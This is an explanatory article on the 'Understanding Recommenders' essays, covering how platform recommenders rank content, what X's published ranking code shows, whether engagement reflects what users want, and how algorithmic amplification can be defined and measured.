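# The "Understanding Recommenders" essays by Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Priyanjana Bengani

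## The essay series and what platform documents show about recommenders

*Understanding Recommenders* is a series of public essays on recommender systems, or recommenders. These are the algorithms that online platforms use to choose which items, from a large set, to show a user. The Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News each depend on one. Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani wrote the series in 2022 and added two follow-ups in April 2023.

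### The authors and the essays

At the time, Stray was a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, Bengani was a senior research fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, and Thorburn was a doctoral researcher at King's College London. They gave these positions in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022). Thorburn lists the series as a project for the Berkeley center in his author profile at The Conversation.

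Thorburn explained the purpose of the series in a January 2023 interview with STAI CDT (2023), a doctoral training center for safe and trusted AI. The three wanted to reach people in policy and civil society who may have no technical background, without losing technical nuance, and they hoped each piece would serve as a reference for some years. Stray writes on a personal website that the series also aims to explain how to build recommenders that are better for people and society.

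The opening essay, on how recommenders work, dates from February 2022. The essay on preferences followed on March 11, according to *Preferences in Recommender Systems*, reading notes by the blogger afairless (2023). The essay on transparency came out on August 8. The other four of the seven themes are engagement, amplification, measurement and influence on users. The April 2023 follow-ups returned to two of the harder topics, how to measure amplification and how feedback loops form between users and algorithms.

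Thorburn told STAI CDT that regulators, platform employees and researchers had responded well to the essays, but this is the authors' own account. Outside use of the essays is easier to check. In *Recommended Selves* (2025), the philosopher Étienne Brown builds on their description of the technology. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's guide for policymakers, *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), shows the same four stages in a figure whose caption differs from the essays' by one word.

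### From every available item to a slate

The opening essay, *How Platform Recommenders Work*, describes a pipeline that starts with everything a platform could show and ends with the few items a user sees.

The first step is moderation, in which automated filters remove items from the pool that the platform forbids or could be liable for hosting, such as hate speech, copyright violations or public health misinformation. The filters leave some items in the pool but flag them to be ranked lower later. Policy teams, human raters and appeals also affect what people see, but Stray, Thorburn and Bengani use "moderation" only for the automated step.

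Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might plausibly interest the user. On feeds that mostly carried posts from followed accounts, as Facebook's and Twitter's did in 2022, the candidates were whatever those accounts had posted since the user's last visit, plus highly ranked posts the user had not yet seen. Netflix and Google News can't rely on followed accounts, so platforms like these typically run a smaller, less accurate version of their ranking model over all the remaining items. Engineers may train the small model to imitate the large one. *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, by Chris Meserole at Brookings, notes that by early 2020 people were uploading 720,000 hours of video to YouTube a day, and no company can afford to run its best model over all of it each time someone opens the app.

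Ranking scores the remaining candidates and sorts them by score. Because each post is scored independently of the others, the top of the list can be monotonous. It might contain ten posts about the same political scandal because each of them alone would draw a reaction. Re-ranking corrects this by making the list more varied. Instagram's Explore page penalizes successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many videos in any stretch of the list may closely resemble each other. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani point out that more variety is not always better, since someone following breaking news or playing one genre of music wants similar items.

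The items at the top of the re-ranked list form the slate, the final set shown to the user. A separate recommender may insert advertisements between these items.

### The value model

Thorburn and colleagues call the formula behind the ranking score a value model. Its main ingredient is engagement, meaning the recorded ways a user interacts with an item: clicking, liking, commenting, sharing, watching. For each pairing of user and item, machine-learning models trained on past behavior estimate how likely each of these actions is. The value model multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results. Brown reproduces the authors' simplified version, with weights chosen only for illustration:

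Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Dwell time is how long the user spends looking at the item.

The probabilities come from training, but the company sets the weights. It can favor the behavior it cares about most, as YouTube does with watch time. It can also give negative weights to actions that signal disapproval, such as tapping "See Fewer Posts Like This" on Instagram. Facebook personalizes weights for each user. Google and LinkedIn have used an algorithm to find the weights that do best on some overriding metric, such as whether people keep coming back. Weights need regular adjustment because the meaning of an action changes with the interface. If designers enlarge the like button, more people press it, and a like becomes weaker evidence that they valued the post.

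The authors base their claim that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement" on the last three terms of the formula. They call such terms integrity signals. These estimate what the item is, whereas the engagement terms estimate what the user will do with it. Integrity signals are one kind of non-engagement signal, along with survey answers and quality ratings.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much one such term can do. Suppose the formula is

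Score = 1 × P(like) + 4 × P(comment) + 6 × P(share) − 10 × P(low quality)

and two posts compete for the top place.

| (invented numbers) | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | P(low quality) | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Post B gets half as many likes as A but more comments and shares, so it ranks well above A on engagement alone. A 5% chance that B is low quality lowers its score by 0.50, which puts it behind A. With any penalty weight below 7.6, B would still come first.

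So the authors' claim is true but weaker than it may sound. A platform satisfies it by including any integrity term at all, however small. Nor does a non-engagement term prove that the company wants something other than engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute observes that platforms may value variety because a repetitive feed undermines engagement in the long run, and the same could hold for a penalty on clickbait. (Whether engagement tracks what people want is a question the authors treat in a separate essay.)

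### What public sources can establish

Thorburn and colleagues worked from company blog posts, academic papers by platform employees, journalistic investigations and leaked documents. They acknowledge that each type of source has limitations and base their conclusions on the patterns that recur across all of them.

This is a reasonable method for learning the general architecture. YouTube's engineers published a paper in 2016 describing separate candidate generation and ranking, so YouTube almost certainly built such a system. The paper is much weaker evidence of what YouTube runs six years later. Company blog posts contain what the company was willing to publicize, and a leak contains candid internal material from one firm at one moment. None of these sources gives outsiders the current weights, the trained models or a record of what users saw. The Mozilla Foundation likewise complained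 that outsiders know recommenders are cascades of models and rules but know little about what those models optimize for.

Other explainers agree with the essay, but their agreement adds limited support because the writers were largely reading the same kinds of documents. Brookings published a description of nearly the same pipeline. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also puts engagement prediction at the core, but notes that the code that calculates engagement may be a small fraction of the whole. Narayanan drew on the research literature, the companies' thin documentation and the Facebook files leaked by Frances Haugen, and said he had no knowledge beyond what was already public.

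Thorburn and colleagues are careful at one point to say only that weighted scores seem to be standard at the major news and social media recommenders about which public information exists. Their closing line, that recommenders "all work on the same basic principles," is a broader claim than that information can support.

### The code that Twitter and X published

In March 2023, Twitter (now X) published code for its "For You" feed on the code-sharing site GitHub, which allowed a better check of the essay's description. An accompanying file gave the ranking formula as a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, just as the essay had described. In the first version, a like had half the weight of a retweet, a reply had 27 times the weight, and a reply that the tweet's author answered had 75 times, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by NYU's Center for Social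 Media and Politics. Twitter revised the file soon afterward, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new reply weight as 13.5. Predicted negative feedback also weighed heavily, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Twitter did not release the trained models or the data, so outsiders could confirm the form of the formula but could not reconstruct anyone's feed.

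X published the first release of a rebuilt system on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Its central component is a transformer (the kind of neural network behind large language models) that X's engineers adapted from Grok-1. The transformer uses a user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions to estimate how likely that user is to take each possible action on each candidate post. In the notes to its May release, X (2026) said it had eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics.

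Researchers told Engadget in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the early code was not very useful for understanding how X works. X filled one of the gaps on August 13 by adding the working weights and the code that filters posts, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site. The most detailed walk-through of that release is an unsigned blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer read the code with the help of AI. Its details deserve some caution, though they match X's own description where the two overlap.

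Ranking still takes the form the essay describes. X defines a post's score as the sum, over all actions, of each action's predicted probability times its weight. Weights are positive for actions such as liking and sharing, and negative for blocking, muting and reporting. The May notes list fifteen predicted actions, and by August there were about sixty. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a like then had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20, and a report −234.

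These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of actions people have already taken. The headline of Antipov's article, which translates as "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like," is close to a misreading. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link (invented figures again), the like adds 0.025 to the score and the copied link only 0.01, despite its larger weight.

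X's May list also lacks integrity signals. All fifteen terms are things a user might do, and none is an estimate of whether the post is clickbait or low-quality news, the kind of term on which the authors based their "not solely for engagement" claim. X deals with such content elsewhere, through classifiers that detect spam and rule-breaking and a filter that drops offending posts. The August code also adjusts the score after the sum. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and it can lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place in the feed. The claim still holds for X, but mostly because of steps outside the value model.

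That division may already be less clear. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the early December 2026 release by a user, Mick, reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that, by X's own description, a labeled post gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is not in the public code.

The essay's account of candidate generation also holds up, though the sources of posts have changed. One component of X's system fetches recent posts from followed accounts. Another searches posts from the whole platform by turning the user and every post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Engineers call this a two-tower model. Meserole described it as the standard design for ranking, but X now uses it for retrieval, which takes less computation, and ranks posts with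 the transformer. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the number of candidates at a few thousand, so the essay's figure of 500 does not fit X today. Its picture of Twitter as a feed drawn mainly from followed accounts does not fit either.

X still re-ranks posts after scoring them, for the reason the essays gave. It deliberately prevents the transformer from comparing candidates with one another, so that a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch. Variety therefore has to come from a later step. An author's top post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5% and the one after that 43.75%, with the amount above a 25% floor halving each time. Another procedure balances score against similarity among roughly the top 150 posts.

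The essay matches X's system least well on moderation. Thorburn and colleagues put moderation at the start of the pipeline and wrote that platforms typically perform it once, removing the same items for everybody. At X, some filters run before scoring and remove duplicates, old posts and posts from accounts the user has blocked, but the check for spam, violence and gore comes after ranking. The system selects 50 posts and shows 35, so it has spares to replace those that fail the check. The check also depends on the viewer. Following a post's author switches off 26 of the rules, so X can hide a post from strangers and show it to followers. Thorburn and colleagues allowed that moderation may happen at several points, but they did not anticipate that the rules would vary with whom a person follows.

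The weights go out of date quickly, and one quoted from a published file may have been in use for only a few weeks. Mick traces the weight for "not interested" through five values, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. Over the same months the weight on a like appears to have risen from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty shrank relative to a like, from about 86 to 1 to about 79 to 1.

The evidence is thinner for other companies. The 2025 guide from the Knight-Georgetown Institute keeps all four stages, and The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) lists candidate generation, scoring and refining, but both are summaries for a general audience and offer no new evidence from inside a platform. In March 2025, Netflix engineers described a shared model of users' tastes that underlies many of the company's separate recommenders, according to AI Engineer's *Recommendation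 systems*. X remains the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, so the evidence that the pipeline has outlasted the move to language-model technology comes mainly from X. There, the new technology replaced the components that predict engagement but left the weighted sum of predictions in place.

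## What people want: theory, surveys and platform experience

A platform that ranks by predicted engagement relies on the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Economists call this revealed preference. The alternative is stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. Two of the essays from spring 2022 examine the assumption.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Stray worked, announced both essays. According to CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), the essay on preferences explains that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want, or what is best for them. These claims are separate, since someone who watches videos until two in the morning may not have wanted to, or may have wanted to and still be worse off. Taken literally, the first claim is too strong, because choices are surely some evidence of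 what people want, but it is defensible to say that choices alone are not enough to establish it.

The essay on engagement was out by early May. CHAI's *What's Right and What's Wrong with Optimizing for Engagement* (2022) describes it as explaining why platforms often optimize for engagement despite known harms, and why they will probably continue.

### Where choices mislead

Clickbait is the clearest failure of revealed preference. Readers click on a headline before they read the article, so the click reflects their curiosity but not whether the article satisfied it. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* cites clickbait as proof that a click doesn't mean an item is good.

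Stray made the point more generally in an interview with Hendrix (2024) for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He called engagement an ambiguous signal because the platform does not learn what the person experienced after the click. Likes are ambiguous too. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, give the example of someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys. The person may like the awards, the artist or the dress.

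Habit and regret are harder cases because people know what they are getting and choose it anyway. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterward that they don't like it. Iyer described this as a gap between what people want and what they "want to want."

### Two selves and a bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled this gap mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

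In the model, a user sees one item after another, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts first. With probability p, an item appeals to it and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It begins the session interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. An item is worth v on average while that interest lasts, and nothing afterwards. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

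A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self gets the items it came for, which number 1/(1 − q) on average. The user then remains until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives two formulas:

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and decides whether to open the app. If the net value would be negative, the user doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

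Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, so the user comes for five items and gains 1 from each.

| (invented numbers) | q | p | Items the user came for | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content that is harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Content that stays interesting longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
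| Content that is harder still to put down | 0.80 | 0.85 | – | – | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the session from five items to eight. One raises the value to the user from 5 to 8 and the other cuts it to 2, but a platform that measures only session length would see the same improvement in both. If it keeps raising p until sessions reach ten items, the user gains nothing, and any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only p varies, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero.

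Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, though. If v rises with p, say as 2 + 0.8p, the net value climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions are longest. While p is below 0.5, a platform that pursued engagement would also benefit its users.

The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy. A company that gave up advertising could still make the host's mistake if it inferred what people want from what they do. The model shows only what can happen, and it contains no data on whether real platforms have mostly moved toward chips or toward salad. It also assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app, which favors platforms if people also open apps out of habit.

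### The case for engagement

In defense of engagement, Stray told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that people spend more of their time on things that matter to them. The two-selves model supports a weak version of this argument. In the model, a user who keeps returning expects a net value of at least zero, but returning doesn't show how much they gain, because a user who gains 2 returns just as one who gains 8 does.

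Engagement data are also plentiful. Every session produces them automatically, whereas platforms show surveys to only a small fraction of users. Settings that let people adjust their own feeds also provide little data, because no more than a few percent of users on most platforms use them.

A recommender can't help people who have left the platform, so whether people keep using it also matters. Cunningham and colleagues collected experiments in which platforms gave some users a roughly chronological feed. In 2020 this reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The comparison groups had the full production ranking, which includes quality terms as well as predicted engagement, so the difference in usage can't be attributed to predicted engagement alone.

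In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) add that a recommender must be useful to its operator by some measure. The 21 authors, several from Meta, Google and Spotify, also ask critics what platforms should optimize for, if not engagement. An optimizer needs a target, which a list of harms to avoid does not provide.

### Twitter's ranking against users' own ratings

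One possible target is what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well Twitter's ranking matched it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

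Overall, people preferred the algorithm's choices, but only by a very small 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much the answers vary). However, they rated the political tweets the algorithm chose 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed.

Across all tweets, those the algorithm chose also expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or own side (0.24 SD). After reading them, participants felt worse about their opponents (0.17 SD).

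Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spend more time on the engagement-ranked feed. For political tweets, then, time spent conflicts with what people say they want, though the two agree for tweets as a whole. It is unclear why the algorithm did so little better than a chronological feed. Part of the answer may be that people choose deliberately which accounts to follow, so a chronological feed already reflects much of their stated preference.

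Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that the person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. This weakens the hope that using stated preferences will make feeds less divisive. The result is exploratory, and each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Readers might welcome civil tweets from opponents if the pool contained more of them.

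The three-point rating scale produced many ties, which the researchers also tried breaking in favor of tweets without hostility toward opponents. This greatly reduced the hostility and avoided the tilt toward the reader's own side. But the rule was based on the researchers' idea of a good feed, and no user had asked for it.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The audit is also not fully independent of the essays, because CHAI funded it and Milli and Carroll had given feedback on the preferences essay. However, the team registered its main hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

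### What platform staff reported

Companies have much more data on these questions than outsiders do, and some of their staff have discussed what they've learned with each other. Stray lists a December 2025 article in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences* about an off-the-record discussion among representatives of eight platforms. The 2024 preprint by Cunningham and colleagues, which Stray coauthored, describes what appears to be the same meeting. It brought together 18 people, who represented seven platforms, along with former employees of an eighth. They spent eight hours refining 20 propositions about ranking, and the authors then matched each one with whatever public evidence they could find.

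The format encouraged candor, but readers can't check the private claims because they can't tell which company reported what. Much of the public evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents. Stray told Hendrix that one goal was to document cases where doing right by users is good for business, so the collection probably leans toward such cases.

The most useful of these results show that the effects of a ranking change can reverse over time. Facebook removed some of the quality terms, such as the clickbait penalty, from the ranking for a random group of users. After one month the group was seeing about 0.4% more items than other users, but after two years it was less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. Platforms typically decide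 whether to launch a change after an experiment of one to two weeks, which would have been misleading in both cases.

Many workshop participants reported that popular posts tend to be of lower quality, and some found the pattern stronger for political and health content. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher in the feed. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked civic and health content differently.

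Five of the seven platforms surveyed users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Because so few people answer, a platform trains a model to predict each user's answer and adds the prediction to its value model. Stray points out that this uses the same technology as predicting a click. The predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, so they account for roughly 4% of the variation. Even so, when Facebook included predicted "worth your time" answers in its ranking of political content for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

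The Knight-Georgetown Institute, by contrast, calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive." Companies that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement may be unusually interested in those alternatives.

In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that item surveys help to retain users. Meta has since published some in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which describes a survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's older rules of thumb classed a video as matching someone's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In an experiment with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better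 retention.

The survey model takes the main system's engagement predictions as its inputs. The survey answers therefore train the system to interpret engagement data, which it still uses. This is a good reason to expect the engagement essay's forecast to hold.

### When answers mislead as well

The company also decides what to ask. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested asking users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers were a better predictor of whether people came back the next day than engagement or answers about interest or time well spent. But users were forecasting their own engagement, and they could truthfully answer "very likely" about posts they would rather not be shown.

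Small changes in wording also affect survey answers. Workshop participants had often seen answers differ greatly depending on whether the question was if a post makes you angry or if it would make people angry. Nearly everybody answers 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies demoting content it already wanted to demote. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

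Questions about people's lives as a whole come closer to measuring welfare, but the answers barely change when the ranking does. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major revision of its feed and found no difference in general well-being between those who had it and a group that had gone without it for six months. The revision may not have affected well-being, or the question may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect.

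The usual justification for recommenders is that they estimate people's preferences and so give people items that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, raise the more basic objection that this justification is defective, because the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related and relies on economic theories that behavioral research has since contradicted. They outline a research program to develop such an account.

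The objection is a fair one against a designer who treats clicks as welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues are less exposed to it, since they specify which preferences count, but they simply stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. The Twitter audit suggests why that needs an argument. When people judged tweets one by one, their ratings favored hearing less from political opponents, and it is far from obvious that this is good for them. (It is also doubtful that someone who taps an answer to a pop-up question is being very reflective.)

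A platform can demote clickbait without a theory of welfare, because clickbait does poorly on both surveys and long-run retention. The theory matters when these measures conflict, and more data of the same kinds will not resolve the conflict.

Stray and colleagues start from values, meaning what people consider important in life, to avoid relying solely on preferences. They include the values of creators and of people who don't use the platform. One of their cases is a user who seems to have an eating disorder and asks for dieting videos. They ask whether the platform is allowed to refuse the request, or obliged to, if research indicates that such videos harm people with the disorder. The user's clicks and stated wish both favor showing the videos, and to refuse, the platform would have to infer an illness and overrule the user. Stray and colleagues leave the question open. They offer no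 general theory of whose values should prevail, and they list resolving such trade-offs among the field's unsolved problems. They compiled their list of values from earlier documents and refined it with about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members are companies, universities, media organizations and civil society groups.

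## Amplification and transparency: what can be measured on a running platform

Lawmakers who want to hold a platform responsible for the spread of harmful posts often say that its algorithm "amplified" them. By 2022 the word had appeared in several US bills and in the draft of the European Union's Digital Services Act, none of which defined it precisely. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) asked how a judge with access to a platform's internal data could decide whether amplification had occurred. They found that people use the word in roughly three ways.

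### Three meanings of one word

In the first sense, a platform amplifies a post if the post reaches more people than it would have under some other design. Anyone applying this definition has to choose the other design, and the usual choice is a chronological feed. That makes sense on platforms where people mainly follow accounts, but a chronological list of every new upload on YouTube or Spotify would be useless. A chronological feed also isn't neutral, because it favors accounts that post often and does nothing to limit spam.

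The judge would also have to decide what to count (people who saw a headline, clicked on it or shared it) and how large an increase matters. Under the proposed Health Misinformation Act, somebody would also first have to determine which items on the whole platform are health misinformation. Platforms have rarely run the alternative design, so an expert would usually have to simulate it, including how people would have posted under it. The researchers who can do this often work for platforms or closely with them, which may limit their independence as witnesses.

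In the second sense, amplifying a post means little more than showing it. The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act covers the "material enhancement" of the prominence of some information relative to other information. Space in a feed is limited, so anything a platform shows gains prominence at the expense of something else. On this reading, banning the amplification of a type of content comes close to banning the content, and a platform might be liable merely for failing to suppress it.

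In the third sense, which concerns control, a platform amplifies an item if the user didn't ask for it or can't tell why it appeared. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act takes this approach, exempting rankings that a reasonable user would find obvious, such as chronological or alphabetical order, and results that a user specifically searched for. A judge would have to decide whether, for example, someone who searches for "politics" has asked for conspiracy theories about politicians. People also use recommenders so that they don't have to request each item.

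The bills can also conflict. The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act would attach liability to amplification that relies on "information specific to an individual," which arguably includes a list of followed accounts. A chronological feed of those accounts could therefore be exempt under another bill but risk liability under this one.

Stray and colleagues suggest that people state their specific concern instead of using the word "amplification". Those who want to limit certain content could say that it does enough harm to outweigh speech rights, and that it had a stated percentage more reach under one system than it would have had under another. Those who care about control could say that the user did not ask to see the item, and those who care about transparency could say that the user does not know why it appeared. The remedies for these concerns are, respectively, "circuit breakers"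 that slow sharing, a compulsory chronological option, and required explanations. Plainer wording forces the speaker to name the alternative system, but reach remains just as hard to measure.

### Twitter's chronological control group

Unusually for a platform, Twitter kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed when it introduced a ranked one in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared that group with a sample, four times as large, of users who had the ranked feed. The researchers did the work for Twitter, one of them as a paid consultant.

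For any set of tweets on a given day, let R be the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of them, and C the number in the chronological group. The amplification ratio is

Amplification = [(R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1] × 100%

The 4 corrects for the different sizes of the groups, and the added constants keep the ratio defined when C is zero. A person counts as having seen a tweet if at least half of it was on the screen for half a second. A ratio of 0% means people in the two groups were equally likely to see the tweets, and 100% means people with the ranked feed were twice as likely to see them.

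The researchers calculated the ratio for 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the main right-wing party had a higher ratio than the main left-wing party. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally had lower ratios than moderate parties.

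When the researchers calculated a ratio for each politician, however, they found no significant link between ratio and party. Some politicians had ratios of up to 400%, while others reached fewer people on the ranked feed than on the chronological one.

The two results are compatible because politicians in the same party share some of their audience, and the party's ratio counts each person only once. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and the groups of users are the same size.

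| (invented numbers) | Reach of each politician, chronological | Reach of each politician, ranked | Individual ratio | Reach of party, chronological | Reach of party, ranked | Party ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 100 | 150 | 50% | 200 | 240 | 20% |
| Party B | 100 | 150 | 50% | 150 | 240 | 60% |

All four politicians gain equally from ranking. On the chronological feed, party A's two politicians have separate audiences, while party B's share 50 people. On the ranked feed, the two politicians in each party share 60. Ranking therefore brings party B more people who had not been seeing either of its politicians than it brings party A. The party ratio is the better measure of how many more people hear from a party at all, and the individual ratios show how ranking affects each member's audience. Very active politicians can also dominate a party's ratio.

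The differences between parties are more informative than the size of any one ratio. People with the ranked feed saw far more tweets a day than people on the chronological feed, so they came across more of almost everything. The ranked feed also included tweets from accounts they did not follow. Both facts help explain why every party had a positive ratio.

The control group was also not fully isolated, because its members saw tweets that people with the ranked feed had shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this shrank the measured differences. They could not determine why the right did better. One possibility is that parties use Twitter differently, in which case the ranking may have rewarded a style of posting.

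### Five requirements for a measure

In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) proposed a way to use the word "amplification", a year after warning against it. They define relative algorithmic amplification as the change in an item's distribution under one algorithm compared with another, holding user behavior constant. A useful measure should be defined for specific content, a specific baseline and a specific period. It should also count impressions and separate the algorithm's effect from that of user behavior.

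The Twitter study's analysis of news links shows why the definition of content matters. When the researchers sorted outlets by AllSides' bias ratings, partisan outlets had higher ratios than centrist ones, and the right's were slightly higher than the left's. When they used Ad Fontes' ratings, the partisan left had an unusually low ratio of 10.5%. The two organizations disagree most about which outlets belong on the left.

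Whether a post counts as amplified can depend on the baseline. Suppose a hypothetical post gets 1,200 impressions today. It was amplified compared with a chronological feed, where it would have had 1,000, but not compared with the platform's previous algorithm, under which it would have had 1,500.

| Baseline | Impressions under baseline | Impressions now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
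| Previous algorithm | 1,500 | 1,200 | −20% |

With a threshold of 10%, which the authors used as an illustration in 2022, a judge would find that the platform amplified the post by the first comparison and reduced its reach by the second. Stray and colleagues hold that no single baseline is correct and recommend comparing several algorithms.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani prefer impressions to likes or shares because users have little control over which posts appear, whereas likes and shares depend more on the users. Strictly speaking, the Twitter ratio doesn't measure impressions. It counts people, so someone who saw ten of a party's tweets in a day counts the same as someone who saw one.

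Separating the algorithm's effect from that of people's behavior is much harder. If a party's posts get many impressions, the algorithm may favor them, or people may engage with them more. A platform could tell these apart by switching algorithms if people's behavior stayed the same, but a new algorithm changes what people see, and so what they click on and post. In the example above, suppose people scroll 20% further on the current feed than on the chronological one. The post then makes up the same share of what they see on both feeds. Its extra impressions all come from the extra scrolling, so its amplification would be zero if behavior were held constant.

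Randomized experiments on the platform help, though people in the two groups may still start to behave differently. Researchers can also tell participants to follow a script, such as always clicking the third recommended video. This keeps behavior constant, but real users don't behave that way.

The last requirement is difficult to meet because adaptation is slow. In some experiments users took three to six months to adjust. Publishers adjust too. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some switched to sensational posts about crime. Even a trial on half of a platform's users cannot isolate these effects, because the two halves interact. Trials in one country at a time and long-term control groups are partial solutions.

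These last two requirements are also in tension, because slow adaptation consists largely of changes in user behavior, which the definition holds constant. A short-run figure fits the definition better, but a regulator considering a permanent rule needs the long-run one. The authors accept that only short-run effects may be measurable.

The definition is still useful for reading other studies, because researchers use "amplification" for different quantities. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X, compares how often an account appears in the feeds of left- or right-leaning test accounts with how often it appears in the feeds of politically balanced ones. All the test accounts use the same algorithm, so the comparison measures personalization and does not show what a different algorithm would have done.

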